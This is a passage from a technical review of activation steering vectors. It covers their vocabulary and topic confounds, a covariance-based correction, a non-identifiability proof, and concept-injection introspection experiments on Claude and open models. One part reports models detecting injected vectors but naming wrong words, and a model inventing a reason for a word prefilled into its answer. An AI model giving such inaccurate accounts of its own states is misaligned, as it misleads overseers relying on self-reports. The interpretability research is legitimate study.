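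As in AxBench, high accuracy is therefore almost no evidence that the vectors encode more than vocabulary. To test whether they do, the researchers took ten pairs, replaced the 30 words most typical of each pole with bland nouns such as "thing" and "place", and computed the vectors again. Eight of the ten new vectors had cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. The cosine was 0.91 for "universalism" and 0.78 for "utilitarian push". Replacing 60 other words instead left every cosine at 0.98 or above.

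This rules out only the simplest version of the vocabulary explanation, in which a handful of telltale words produce the whole vector. Sixty words are a small part of the vocabulary of 400 stories, and a story without "sorry" and "admit" can still contain "fault", "regret" and "own up". It would help to know whether word frequencies could still separate the masked stories. If they could, the high cosines might only show that the remaining vocabulary produces a similar vector. The test also covered only ten pairs, and one of them changed a lot.

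Even when the original and masked vectors have a cosine of 0.95, about a tenth of the original vector's squared length lies outside the masked vector's direction. In the NormBank experiment on answer letters, a component with only 15 per cent of the squared length produced nearly all of the effect. Steering with the masked vectors would show whether the part that masking removed has a similarly large effect.

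The researchers counted words in steered text for 20 pairs. The 20 words most typical of the target pole rose from 1.87 per cent of Qwen's words without steering to 3.99 per cent at the highest strength. This increase would occur under either explanation, because a text that expresses compassion will contain more words about kindness. Pairs with a larger increase had only somewhat better steering scores (rank correlation 0.36).

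Activations on single tokens are a little more informative. In the middle layers of Qwen, a token's score along a vector depended much more on the words before it than on the token itself, and punctuation marks gave the clearest signal. The scores therefore reflect more than whether the current word is typical of the concept, but a running count of such words would produce much the same pattern.

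Prompts with fixed wording avoid this problem, so the drug doses are better evidence than the masking. Scherbakov and colleagues repeated that test with Tylenol, ibuprofen and cough syrup, and used the number of steps a person had walked to control for larger numbers. In all three model families, they found vectors that rose with the dose and stayed flat for the steps. They had picked the two best of 1,036 vectors for each model by this criterion, so the result shows that some of the vectors respond to meaning when the words stay the same, but it is weak evidence about the rest. Most of the concepts have no dose to vary, but researchers could write sentence pairs that use nearly the same words and express opposite poles, as they did with "not" for truth.

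## Planted confounds and interchangeable vectors

Masking words and changing a drug dose give only indirect evidence about a vector, because nobody knows the true direction for a concept in a real model. Researchers can work around this by planting a confound in the texts, so they know at least one thing the vector shouldn't contain, or by building artificial activations around a direction they chose.

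### A planted topic

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) planted a topic in the texts for ten AxBench concepts. They sorted the instructions into five topics by their activations and made two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and in the other about 90 per cent of the examples came from a single topic. For each set, they subtracted the mean activation over all the concepts from a concept's mean activation and steered with the result.

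With the planted topic, this difference of means had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic's direction, so the topic made up 72 per cent of the vector's squared length. The vector's AxBench score fell 46 per cent, from 0.565 to 0.306.

Their correction uses the texts for the other concepts to decide which parts of the vector to discard:

1. Average the mean activations of all the concepts to get a grand mean $\mu_G$. The target concept's displacement is $\delta_t = \mu_t - \mu_G$, which is the uncorrected vector.
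2. For each concept $c$, compute a scatter matrix $S_c$, the average of $(a-\mu_G)(a-\mu_G)^\top$ over its activations $a$. For a direction $u$ of length 1, $u^\top S_c\, u$ is the mean squared distance of those activations from the grand mean along $u$. It is large if the concept's texts vary along $u$, or if they all sit far out on one side.
3. Subtract the average scatter of the other concepts, multiplied by a weight $r$:

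$$A_t = S_t - r\,\overline{S}_{\text{others}}$$

4. Take the $k$ eigenvectors of $A_t$ with the largest eigenvalues. These are the perpendicular directions along which the target's texts scatter most, relative to everyone else's.
5. Project the displacement onto them. With these eigenvectors as the columns of $W$, the corrected vector is $v_t = W W^\top \delta_t$.

To see the effect of the weight, suppose there are ten concepts. Each text for the target concept contains 1 unit of it, and the other texts contain none. The planted topic, also 1 unit where present, appears in 90 per cent of the target's texts and 20 per cent of the others. If the concept and topic directions are perpendicular, the displacement is 0.9 units of concept plus 0.63 units of topic, and its cosine with the topic direction is 0.57.

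If we keep one direction when applying the correction, it hardly helps at $r = 1$. The cosine falls only to 0.55, because the topic is still more prominent in the target's texts than in the others. The cosine falls to 0.24 at $r = 10$ and to 0.07 at $r = 30$. The correction preserves the concept because the other texts barely vary along it.

If the topic never appeared in the other texts, however, no value of $r$ would separate it from the concept. The planted topic was presumably easy to separate, since it was one of five topics in the instructions for the whole set.

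Xenos and colleagues also tested an oracle, which knows the topic's direction $u$ and deletes it by computing $\delta_t - (u\cdot\delta_t)\,u$. The table gives the AxBench scores:

| Vector | Natural topics | Planted topic | Cosine with planted topic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Difference of means | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Corrected vector | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Oracle | – | 0.583 | 0 |

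The corrected vector lost 12 per cent, closing about 86 per cent of the gap between the uncorrected vector and the oracle without using any topic labels. It also scored higher than the plain difference of means without a planted topic, so its advantage can't come only from removing that topic. The oracle deletes one known direction and leaves every other confound in place, so it isn't an upper limit.

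The correction also helped on the full set of 50 concepts. In Gemma 2 9B, the uncorrected difference-of-means vector scored 0.48 and the corrected vector 0.84, though prompting still did better at 1.03. For a concept about dates in programming, the uncorrected vector in Qwen3-8B most strongly promoted the tokens "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", while the corrected vector promoted pieces of date-handling code such as "datetime". Twenty-three human raters, who didn't know which method had produced which answer, ranked five of the methods in the same order as the language model that did the scoring.

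I would be more cautious about explaining all of these gains by the removal of confounds.

 

Cross-validation chose $k$ and $r$ separately for each concept. In a test with seven emotions and three models, it chose $r = 0$ in 5 of the 21 cases. When $r = 0$, the projection does not depend on the scatter of the other concepts and keeps the directions along which the target's own activations lie furthest from the grand mean.

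The method can also remove too much. In one test, scores peaked with 20 other concepts in the pool and fell with 50. Xenos and colleagues suggest that a large pool brings in noise or concepts correlated with the target. The method treats whatever the target shares with related concepts as a nuisance, so a "joyful" vector corrected against many other emotions would probably lose some of its valence, which most people would consider part of joy.

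### Does separation predict closeness to the true direction?

The planted test reveals how much of one confound a vector contains, but the concept's own direction remains unknown. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* used artificial activations to get a known target. Each activation was a sum of overlapping feature directions:

$$a = \alpha f_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \beta_i f_i$$

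The amount $\alpha$ of the true feature $f_0$ came from one distribution for the positive set and another for the negative set. Each time, a few other features, chosen at random, were also active in random amounts. The researchers then compared the difference of means with $f_0$.

The signal-to-noise ratio, which had best predicted steerability in real models, had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the vector's closeness to $f_0$. Its correlation with the number of active features was −0.33, and its correlation with the overlap between feature directions was practically zero. The paper takes this as support for the idea that well-separated sets steer well because their mean difference lies close to the true direction.

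Most of that correlation follows from how the data were built. Let $g$ be the gap in the average amount of $f_0$, $T$ the total variance within each set and $n$ the number of texts per set. Averaging leaves noise with a squared length of about $2T/n$ in the vector, so

$$\mathrm{SNR} \approx \frac{g^2 + 2T/n}{2T}, \qquad \cos^2(v, f_0) \approx \frac{g^2}{g^2 + 2T/n} = 1 - \frac{1}{n\,\mathrm{SNR}}$$

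For a fixed number of texts, a higher ratio therefore always gives a vector closer to the true one. With 100 texts per set, a ratio of 0.02 gives a cosine of 0.71 and a ratio of 0.1 gives 0.95.

But the other features in this experiment are random noise, and none is systematically more common in one set. A confound reverses the relation between separation and cosine. In the earlier example of a vector with 1.0 unit of honesty and 0.6 of answer length, the length difference raises $\|v\|^2$ from 1 to 1.36. If the variances stay the same, the signal-to-noise ratio rises by 36 per cent while the cosine with honesty falls from 1 to 0.86. The artificial test supports using separation to check whether a vector is too noisy, but a planted topic would increase the separation.

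### Why different vectors can steer alike

If neither separation nor a good steering score identifies the right direction, perhaps no test of the model's outputs can. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue this with a short proof in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*.

Let $o(h)$ be the logits that the model computes from an activation $h$ at some layer. The Jacobian $J$ is a matrix that records how much each logit changes for a tiny change in each entry of $h$. For a small steering strength $\alpha$,

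$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

Suppose that some vector $v_0$ has no first-order effect on the logits, so that $J v_0 = 0$. Then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

and steering with $v + v_0$ has the same first-order effect as steering with $v$. Any multiple of $v_0$ would do as well, so infinitely many vectors, pointing in different directions, are interchangeable. All such $v_0$ together form the null space of $J$. If the activation has $d$ entries, the null space has $d - \mathrm{rank}(J)$ dimensions.

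The proof assumes that the model's functions are differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts vary enough for different levels of a trait to produce distinguishable activations, and that steering can change the outputs at all. These assumptions are mild, but they don't guarantee that a suitable $v_0$ exists, which requires the rank of $J$ to be smaller than $d$. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the effective rank is often smaller in large models. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because a model has far more logits than activation entries. If only the effective rank is smaller than $d$, some directions have a very small effect instead of none.

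The proof also doesn't establish equivalence as the paper defines it, which requires two vectors to produce the same outputs on every prompt and at every strength. The Jacobian changes with the prompt, so $v_0$ would have to lie in its null space for every prompt. A direction with no effect on a question about cooking might well affect the answer to a question about law. The proof is also first-order, so it doesn't cover strong steering, where the neglected terms grow with $\alpha^2$.

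The texts, the layer and the token position still determine exactly one difference-of-means vector. But the algebra shows that a vector can steer a model without being the only direction that would, and without every part of it contributing. The NormBank vectors come close to illustrating the second point, since most of their squared length had almost no effect on the choice of letter.

### The experiments on five traits

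Venkatesh and Kurapath also report experiments on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For each trait, they computed a difference of means from 50 pairs of prompts and used it to steer the model at the middle layer. Ready-made text classifiers then scored the outputs for the trait.

In the main test, they added to $v$ a random perpendicular vector $v_\perp$ of length 1 and compared the scores under $v$ and $v + v_\perp$ on 100 new prompts. They used Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average absolute value of $d$ was 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen. If outputs vary independently, two identical conditions with 100 prompts each would differ by about 0.11 on average, so the test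 found almost no difference.

Whether that is surprising depends on the length of $v$, which the description of the test doesn't give. If $v$ had a length of 1, adding $v_\perp$ would turn it by 45 degrees. If it had a length of 10, adding $v_\perp$ would turn it by less than 6 degrees, leaving a cosine of 0.995 between the original vector and the sum, so similar steering would be unsurprising.

The random vectors weren't in the null space either. Venkatesh and Kurapath made them perpendicular to $v$, but a vector perpendicular to $v$ can still affect the logits. An earlier version of the paper estimated that only 20 to 25 per cent of a random vector's squared length lies in the null space. Even that estimate is doubtful, because the method behind the paper's null-space figures identifies directions along which activations rarely vary, and a model could still be very sensitive to those directions.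 The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

A further check measured how far perpendicular vectors of the same length as $v$ moved the raw logits. In Qwen, they moved the logits about as far as steering with $v$ did, whereas a vector in the null space would not have moved them at all. The classifier scores probably stayed the same because a random push changes the output in many small, unrelated ways and rarely makes it more formal or polite.

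When the researchers tried 50 random directions per trait, the average $d$ stayed below 0.2 in seven of the ten combinations of trait and model. It exceeded their threshold in the other three, at 0.24 for politeness in Llama and 0.27 and 0.29 for sentiment in the two models.

### Two vectors with a cosine of −0.54

The difference of means and the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, gave vectors that pointed in different directions but had similar effects. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet their effects differed by a $d$ of only 0.19. Over all ten combinations, cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32 and no $d$ was larger than 0.26.

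The algebra allows this, but it demands a lot. If two equally long vectors with cosine $c$ have exactly the same first-order effect, each must have at least a share

$$\frac{1-c}{2}$$

of its squared length in the null space. For a cosine of −0.54, this is 77 per cent.

A simpler explanation is that neither vector had much effect. The effect sizes compare the two steered conditions with each other, so they would also be close to zero if steering had changed nothing. A comparison with unsteered outputs would settle this. The paper's sweep over steering strengths starts from zero, but the values of $d$ it reports still compare $v$ with $v + v_\perp$.

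The sign of the principal component is also a problem. A principal component is an axis with no preferred direction, so the cosine could as easily have been +0.54. Researchers usually fix the sign by a rule, such as pointing the component towards the positive examples, but Venkatesh and Kurapath don't state one. If the sign was arbitrary, some of the components should have pushed their trait the wrong way. Three of the ten had negative cosines with the difference of means, but none of them produced a large difference in the scores, which is hard to reconcile with both vectors steering strongly.

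The experiments show that adding a random vector of length 1 hardly changes a classifier's score, and that two methods gave similar scores on these traits. They don't show that the vectors differ by something in the null space, which is what the proof is about.

Better evidence for interchangeable vectors comes from cases where steering clearly works, such as the cones of refusal directions and a set of mutually perpendicular vectors that each make a model write code. Steering with different code-writing vectors at layer 8 produced nearly parallel activations by layer 16, so the layers in between seem to turn different vectors into much the same change. The vectors may simply each have a small component along one true direction. Sixteen perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 0.25 with that direction, and if the rest of each vector has no effect, all sixteen will steer the model the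 same way.

### Judging a direction by the model's response

If outputs alone can't single out a direction, it might help to push an activation slightly along a candidate direction and measure how far the activations in a late layer move, as some interpretability researchers have proposed. Because of superposition, a model has to work despite small accidental amounts of many features in its activations, so it should dampen small pushes in most directions. A smaller push should be enough to move the late-layer activations if it is along a direction the model uses.

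They tested this in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, using differences of means for English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell and male to female, each computed from thirty matched prompts per side. At an early layer, they rotated activations from new prompts towards the candidate direction without changing their length, then measured the change at the second-to-last layer. The random directions were differences between the activations of random web texts. These are a stricter control than vectors drawn uniformly because they favour directions along which real activations vary.

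The difference-of-means directions produced a strong response at much smaller angles than the random ones. SAE features mostly behaved like random directions. The pattern held when the researchers added vectors instead of rotating, measured the change in other ways or pushed at a later layer. The response also roughly matched the effect of steering. In Qwen, the share of Mandarin tokens in the output peaked at about 80 per cent near 20 degrees, close to where the response peaked.

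These early results cover three large and obvious contrasts, and subtler concepts such as honesty may not stand out as clearly. The test is still relevant to the null-space problem, because adding $v_0$ to a vector with no null-space component makes it longer without increasing its first-order effect, which lowers its response per unit of length. Among vectors that steer alike, the one with the strongest response per unit of length therefore has the smallest null-space component. The test may not detect a confound, because the later layers may respond to it as readily as to the concept. The vector with the planted topic, which has a cosine of 0.849 with that topic, might pass easily.

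## Injected words in the introspection experiments on Claude

Researchers inject a vector into the model and ask what it notices. They score the answer as a correct report of the model's internal state if it names the concept on the vector's label, and as a mistake if it names something else. This scoring is reliable only if the label correctly describes what the vector encodes.

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the best-known experiments of this kind and first published them in 2025. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested nine Claude models, of which Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were the most capable. He told the model in the prompt that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. He then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, he added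 a vector to the model's activations, starting just before this question and continuing until the end of the model's answer.

### What a "Tell me about" vector contains

Most of the vectors stand for single words. Lindsey chose 50, from "dust" and "bread" to "secrecy" and "dirigibles", and gave the model the request "Tell me about {word}." He recorded the activation at the last token before the reply, the colon after "Assistant". From this he subtracted the mean activation for the same request with 100 baseline words (99 different ones, since "butterflies" is on the list twice). With $B$ for the baseline words, the vector for a word $w$ is

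$$v_w = a(w) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{b \in B} a(b)$$

The contrast set has 100 texts, but $D_+$ has only one, so the "dust" vector keeps anything that distinguishes the request about dust from the average request. The subtraction removes what all the requests have in common, such as their wording and a general readiness to explain something.

Subtracting the average activation for the baseline words can't remove the intention to talk about dust. At the colon, the model has processed the request and is about to write about dust, so the activation probably contains a plan for the reply as well as the concept. The two always occur together in this prompt, so no choice of baseline words could separate them. That would require prompts that mention dust but ask about something else.

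A word's vector also retains information about the word's category. About 14% of the baseline words are abstract, such as "justice", "patience" and "poverty". If the model represents abstractness as a feature that is 1 for such words and 0 for the rest, the feature has a weight of 1 − 0.14 = 0.86 in the vector for "peace" and −0.14 in the vector for "bread". The vectors for "peace" and "secrecy" would then share a large abstractness component. Rarity works similarly. The baseline mixes everyday words like "rice" with rarer ones like "estuaries", so the "dirigibles" vector probably contains more rarity than average and the "milk" vector less.

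*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, gives some evidence of such shared components. It applies the same recipe to 500 words in an open model, Gemma 3 27B. The cosines between the word vectors averaged close to zero, but their standard deviation was 0.281, about twenty times the 0.014 or so expected for unrelated directions in the model's 5,376-dimensional space. The main axis accounted for 18.4 per cent of the variance and ran roughly from confusion and ambiguity to factual knowledge. Among the words whose injection Gemma detected fairly often, further axes ran from concrete to abstract, from emotions to careers and from casual to formal, so a vector labelled "football" can also contain informality.

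Lindsey first used hand-made pairs of prompts. For an "all caps" vector, he subtracted the activation for a control prompt from the activation for a prompt containing text in capitals. The model wasn't asked to discuss capital letters, so the vector is less likely to include a plan to do so. But capitals usually convey shouting, and when Lindsey injected the vector, Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. He counted this report as correct. It may well be, if the vector represents shouting, but then "all caps" is an incomplete label.

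He chose these pairs and their injection strengths by hand, and presents the results as selected examples. Hand-made pairs are hard to produce in a controlled way, because different models may represent different concepts, at different tokens, in response to the same prompt. With the single-word method he could run many comparable trials, but he always recorded the activation when the model was about to discuss the word.

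### Four criteria and the main result

By Lindsey's definition, a model shows introspective awareness when it describes some aspect of its internal state and the description meets four criteria:

- *Accuracy*: the description is correct.
- *Grounding*: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because training taught it to is accurate but not grounded.
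- *Internality*: the influence of the state on the description stays inside the model. A model that a researcher steers towards some subject may recognise its obsession after a few sentences by reading its own output, which doesn't count.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model represents a fact about its own state, such as "a thought about love", before or while reporting it. Turning an impulse to say "love" into the word "love" isn't enough.

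Lindsey offers only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation. An impulse to say "dust" isn't enough for the model to answer "yes" when asked whether there is an injected thought. The model also has to register something about the impulse, if only that it doesn't fit the context.

Whatever a vector contains, Lindsey either injected it or did not, but the question of what the injected thought is about has a definite answer only if the vector's label is right. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses the same four criteria, but its questions cover only whether and where a perturbation occurred, so its scores don't depend on a label or on interpreting free text.

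Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, affirmed that there was an injected thought before mentioning the word, and identified the word or something closely related. The order mattered because a model that had already written the word could have inferred the injection from its own output. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at strength 2 and the best layer, which was around two thirds of the way through the model. It did about equally well at strength 4. In 100 control trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought.

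Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of layer and strength, so a 20 per cent success rate is about ten successes, with a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. He also picked the best combination from the same results he reported, which tends to make the figure somewhat too high. But chance can't explain the successes. With no false positives in 100 trials, the true false-positive rate is probably below 3 per cent, and a false positive would also have to name the right word to count as a success.

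The failures show that a vector can influence the model's answer without the model reporting an injected thought. With the "ocean" vector, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. At high strengths, the injected concept dominated the answer. The "dust" vector, for example, made the model describe a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. With the "amphitheaters" vector injected in later layers, the model mentioned its "typical amphitheaters" while denying that it detected anything, called this odd, and only then reported an injected thought. Lindsey didn't count such answers, because they fail the internality criterion.

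Training as an assistant seems important. Base models, which haven't had this training, often claimed to detect thoughts when nothing had been injected, and none of them did better on injection trials than would be expected from their false positives.

### What the controls exclude

To test whether the vectors simply make the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected them while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment and whether the model gets tired. Affirmative answers didn't become more common. This is evidence against a strong general bias towards yes, and against the vectors merely making the model less confident in whatever it was going to answer.

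A weaker push could have gone unnoticed, however. *Introspection or entropy?*, which examines concept injection in open models, points out that the same change in logits has hardly any visible effect when the probability of "yes" starts near zero. Another of Lindsey's results gives a rough idea of the problem. When he asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20 to 42 per cent, although only 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept. The odds of "yes" rose by a factor of

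$$\frac{0.42/0.58}{0.20/0.80} \approx 2.9$$

The same factor would raise a probability of 0.1 per cent to 0.3 per cent, too small a change to notice in a few dozen answers about breathing underwater. It would raise a probability of 1 per cent to only about 3 per cent, so a push of this size couldn't produce the main result either. These estimates are rough, because the size of the push may depend on the question.

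Lindsey also injected random vectors to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. They had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength used in the main experiment. Even then, the model reported a thought in only 9 of 100 trials. The direction of a vector therefore matters as well as its length. Like any random control, this one can't show which part of a word vector the model detects. Differences between the activations of random texts would have been a stricter control.

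In the most surprising control, the model detected negated word vectors, $-v_w$, about as well as $v_w$ at strength 4. If it detected word vectors because they shared a component that pushed it towards answering yes, negating them would push it towards no. An inclination to talk about dust can't explain the result either, since negation should reduce that inclination. So detection apparently doesn't require a vector that contains more of some nameable concept.

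With both random and negated vectors, the model named words in no discernible pattern, such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania". Lindsey suspects that it made them up. It is hard to be sure with negated vectors, because negating the "dust" vector subtracts whatever distinguishes "dust" from the baseline words and, as with the corrigibility vector, less of one feature can look like more of another. Still, these trials suggest that a model can detect a vector while misidentifying its meaning, so detecting an injection is no evidence that the vector's label is correct.

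### An inclination to mention the word

The remaining control came from an argument about what the vectors contain. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) warn that in such experiments an intervention may cause an accurate report by a route that bypasses the state being reported. At first they thought that detection in Lindsey's experiment avoided this problem, because an "all caps" vector has nothing to do with the idea of receiving an injection. This reasoning assumes that the vector contains little besides the concept it is labeled with.

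Derek Shiller questioned this assumption in a comment on Morris and Plunkett's post. In his example, a playwright has bet on working the word "aardvark" naturally into a play about a neurosurgeon. When the surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks if the patient notices anything, the playwright has the patient say yes, there is an aardvark. The patient says "yes" only because the playwright needs to introduce the word. If a steering vector contains an intention to mention its concept soon, it could make a model claim to detect an injected thought for the same reason. The objection applies especially to the single-word vectors, because Lindsey recorded them just as the model was about to discuss the word.

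Lindsey responded by changing the end of the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected no injected thought. It could then mention the word whichever answer it gave. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on nine of 50 trials (18 per cent), so it is unlikely that the whole effect comes from the model reporting an injected thought as a way to mention the word. But with so few trials, even a fall from 20 to 12 per cent could have been due to chance, so this may still contribute to the effect.

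Shiller accepted the result as decent evidence but wanted more experiments. In a stronger test, discussed in the same exchange, experimenters would tell the model that the injected thoughts are about one concept while injecting another. An inclination to talk about the injected concept should then make the model more likely to answer "no". Macar and colleagues tried a related approach in open models by penalising any mention of a concept, and the models still detected some injections.

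### Text, prefilled words and deliberate control

Lindsey's other experiments use the same 50 vectors but depend on different parts of their contents.

Another experiment tested whether a model can tell an injected concept from text it has read. A word's vector was injected over the tokens of an unrelated sentence, and the model was asked either to name the word it thought about while reading the sentence or to repeat the sentence. A grader matched the named word to one of ten options, so guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The repetition had to be exact. At moderate injection strengths, Opus 4.1 could often do both, and all the models did well above chance.

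This requires the vector to contain enough about bread to distinguish it from nine other words. A plan to say "bread" would be enough. The vector could also contain the information that "bread" has appeared in the text, because the word was in the request used to produce the vector. However, the model could still copy the sentence without adding "bread", which is evidence against a strong component of this kind. Lindsey considers the result unsurprising because middle and late layers are known to hold representations more abstract than the words of the prompt. He also found that the result depends on details such as the instruction "Answer immediately", without which the Opus models did much worse.

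In the experiment on prefilled words, the vector has to contain the intention to say a word, which is otherwise a confound. Lindsey asked the model for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but filled in the answer himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually apologised and called it an accident. If he had injected the "bread" vector over the earlier sentence, the model apologised less often and sometimes invented a reason for choosing the word. Injecting the vector of a random other word didn't have this effect, and neither did injecting the "bread" vector after the prefilled answer.

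Lindsey interprets this result as the model checking the answer against its earlier intention, which the injection has faked. He finds this plausible because the vectors come from a moment when the model was about to talk about the concept. But a vector that only made the sentence seem to be about bread might have the same effect. The model could then judge "bread" a reasonable answer without consulting any record of what it had intended. The models could still copy the sentence, which shows that the injection hadn't overwritten its words, but it may have changed what they took the sentence to be about. Separating these explanations would require one vector for intending to say a word and another for reading about it.

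The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the model. The layer that had worked best for detecting injected thoughts, two thirds of the way through, was ineffective here, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

The experiment on deliberate control uses the vectors to detect a concept, without injecting them. Lindsey told the model to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about aquariums, and measured the cosine between its activations and the "aquariums" vector. The cosine was higher when the model was told to think about aquariums, but in most models it was above the level for unrelated words even when the model was told not to. Telling the model "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded" (or "punished") had much the same effect as instructing it directly.

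Both versions of the prompt contain the word, so its presence can't explain the difference. Sentences such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums" produced a much smaller difference or none, so a positive or negative phrase near the word can't fully explain it either. The cosine could still reflect a plan to mention aquariums instead of a thought about them. In Opus 4.1, it fell back to the level for unrelated words by the last layer, which suggests that any such plan wasn't to say the word as the next token. In the older Claude 3 models it stayed higher, and Lindsey suggests that they had a stronger impulse to say the word.

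### Does the choice of baseline words matter?

Lindsey lists the vectors among the study's limitations. He writes that they "may carry other meanings for the model besides the one we intend", and recommends repeating the experiments with vectors from several methods.

Later work at Anthropic suggests that a concept vector contains much that Claude can't easily put into words. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the "J-space", a collection of internal patterns that each correspond to a word. Claude can report these patterns when asked what it is thinking about, and reports other representations less well. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the J-space component holds a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of a concept vector's variance. The rest isn't necessarily confounds. But a small component can produce nearly all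 of an effect, as the vectors for answer letters showed, so a correct answer of "bread" may depend on a small part of the vector and reveal little about the rest.

A more specific objection, from 2026, is that Lindsey's results might depend on his contrast set, a single list of 100 baseline words. The vector for a word such as "calm" changes with what one subtracts.

His comparison of categories shows how this could happen. Opus 4.1 did better on abstract nouns, such as "justice" and "betrayal", than on concrete nouns, verbs, countries or famous people. If he subtracted the same baseline throughout, the vectors for abstract nouns kept "abstract" with a weight of 0.86, while those for concrete nouns kept "concrete" with a weight of only 0.14. This difference may partly explain why abstract nouns were easier to detect. It can't be the whole explanation, because the baseline contains no verbs,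 countries or people, so their vectors kept the category in full, and the model still did worse on them. Concrete words also did best in Gemma, although Macar and colleagues used common nouns as the baseline too.

One reply to the objection is that different baseline sets become more alike as they grow. For sets drawn at random from the same pool of words, this is true, and 100 words are already plenty. By the same calculation as for the noise in the story vectors, two vectors for the same typical word, made with separate baseline sets of $N$ words, have a cosine of about

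$$\frac{1}{1 + 1/N}$$

which is 0.91 for 10 baseline words and 0.99 for 100.

Longer word lists don't make the two directions converge if the lists come from different pools. A longer list of concrete nouns gives a better estimate of the mean for concrete nouns, but that mean may be some distance from the mean for verbs. Suppose the two means are half as far apart as a typical word is from its pool's mean, in a direction perpendicular to the word's displacement from that mean. As the lists grow, the cosine between the word's two difference directions then approaches $1/\sqrt{1.25} \approx 0.89$ rather than 1.

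One could test whether the result depends on the contrast words by computing the vectors for the same 50 words with several contrast sets, such as random nouns, abstract nouns only, verbs, and words from the same category as the target. One would then rescale the vectors to equal lengths, inject them at the same layer, and compare how often the model detects and names the word. If the rates change a lot, the original result depends partly on the contrast list. If they don't, the result may still depend on something the sets share. For example, all the sets would consist of requests beginning "Tell me about", so the experiment wouldn't test the effect of that wording.

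A smaller experiment could test the baseline's contribution by injecting only the difference between two baseline means. Before rescaling, switching from one baseline set to the other changes every word's vector by this difference. Because the difference isn't specific to any word, a model that still reported an injected thought would show that the choice of baseline affects detection.

An attempt to test the objection on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was inconclusive because the model showed no introspection. Outside researchers can't run the experiment on Claude because they don't have access to its activations. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviews a year of work on concept injection and finds that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection in open models. He concludes that researchers with special access now need to show that their models are different.

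## Introspection experiments repeated in open models

Several groups without access to Claude have repeated Lindsey's experiment by injecting vectors into models whose weights are public. Most of them used his "Tell me about" recipe, so their vectors probably have the same impurities. These impurities can make a vector's label wrong, which does no harm if the model detects only that something has disturbed its activations, but can make an accurate report look like a mistake if the model's answer depends on what the vector encodes.

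### Detecting an injection and naming it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested Lindsey's 50 words and 771 other nouns in two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They injected each of the 821 vectors at many layers and several strengths, which made 61,575 trials in Qwen and 26,272 in Llama. They scored separately whether the model claimed to detect a thought and whether it named the right concept, leaving out incoherent answers. The ranges below show how much the rates varied with the injection layer:

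| Model | Claims to detect a thought | Names the right concept |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% |

Qwen produced no false positives in 30 control trials, and Llama produced none in 50. These samples are too small to rule out a false-positive rate of several per cent.

Both models often detected an injection but named the wrong word. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 (75 per cent) were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21 per cent. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were on average more concrete and more pleasant than the injected words. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that the model detects something unusual, has no reliable access to what it is, and falls back on a default word. This explanation fits Qwen, which answers "Name a word" with "apple"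 97 per cent of the time, but it fits Llama less well, because Llama gives "apple" a probability of 0.01 per cent on the same request.

Lederman and Mahowald's grading method weakens the evidence from the wrong guesses. They argue that a model with access to the content would make mistakes related to the injected word, but their grader counted related words as correct, even loose associations such as "cold" for "snow", so near misses couldn't appear among the wrong guesses. Still, a model with good access to the content would be unlikely to guess "apple" thousands of times.

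On their account, the model sometimes names the right concept simply because the vector makes it more likely to write the word. To test this, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. Detection in Qwen barely changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often when the injection had been in the middle or later layers. With injections in earlier layers, mentions did not fall significantly, so the traces left in the prompt seem to have been enough to make the model mention the concept.

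The timing of Qwen's guesses also fits their account. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while right ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. The vector apparently takes time to shift the answer away from "apple".

### The control they reinterpreted

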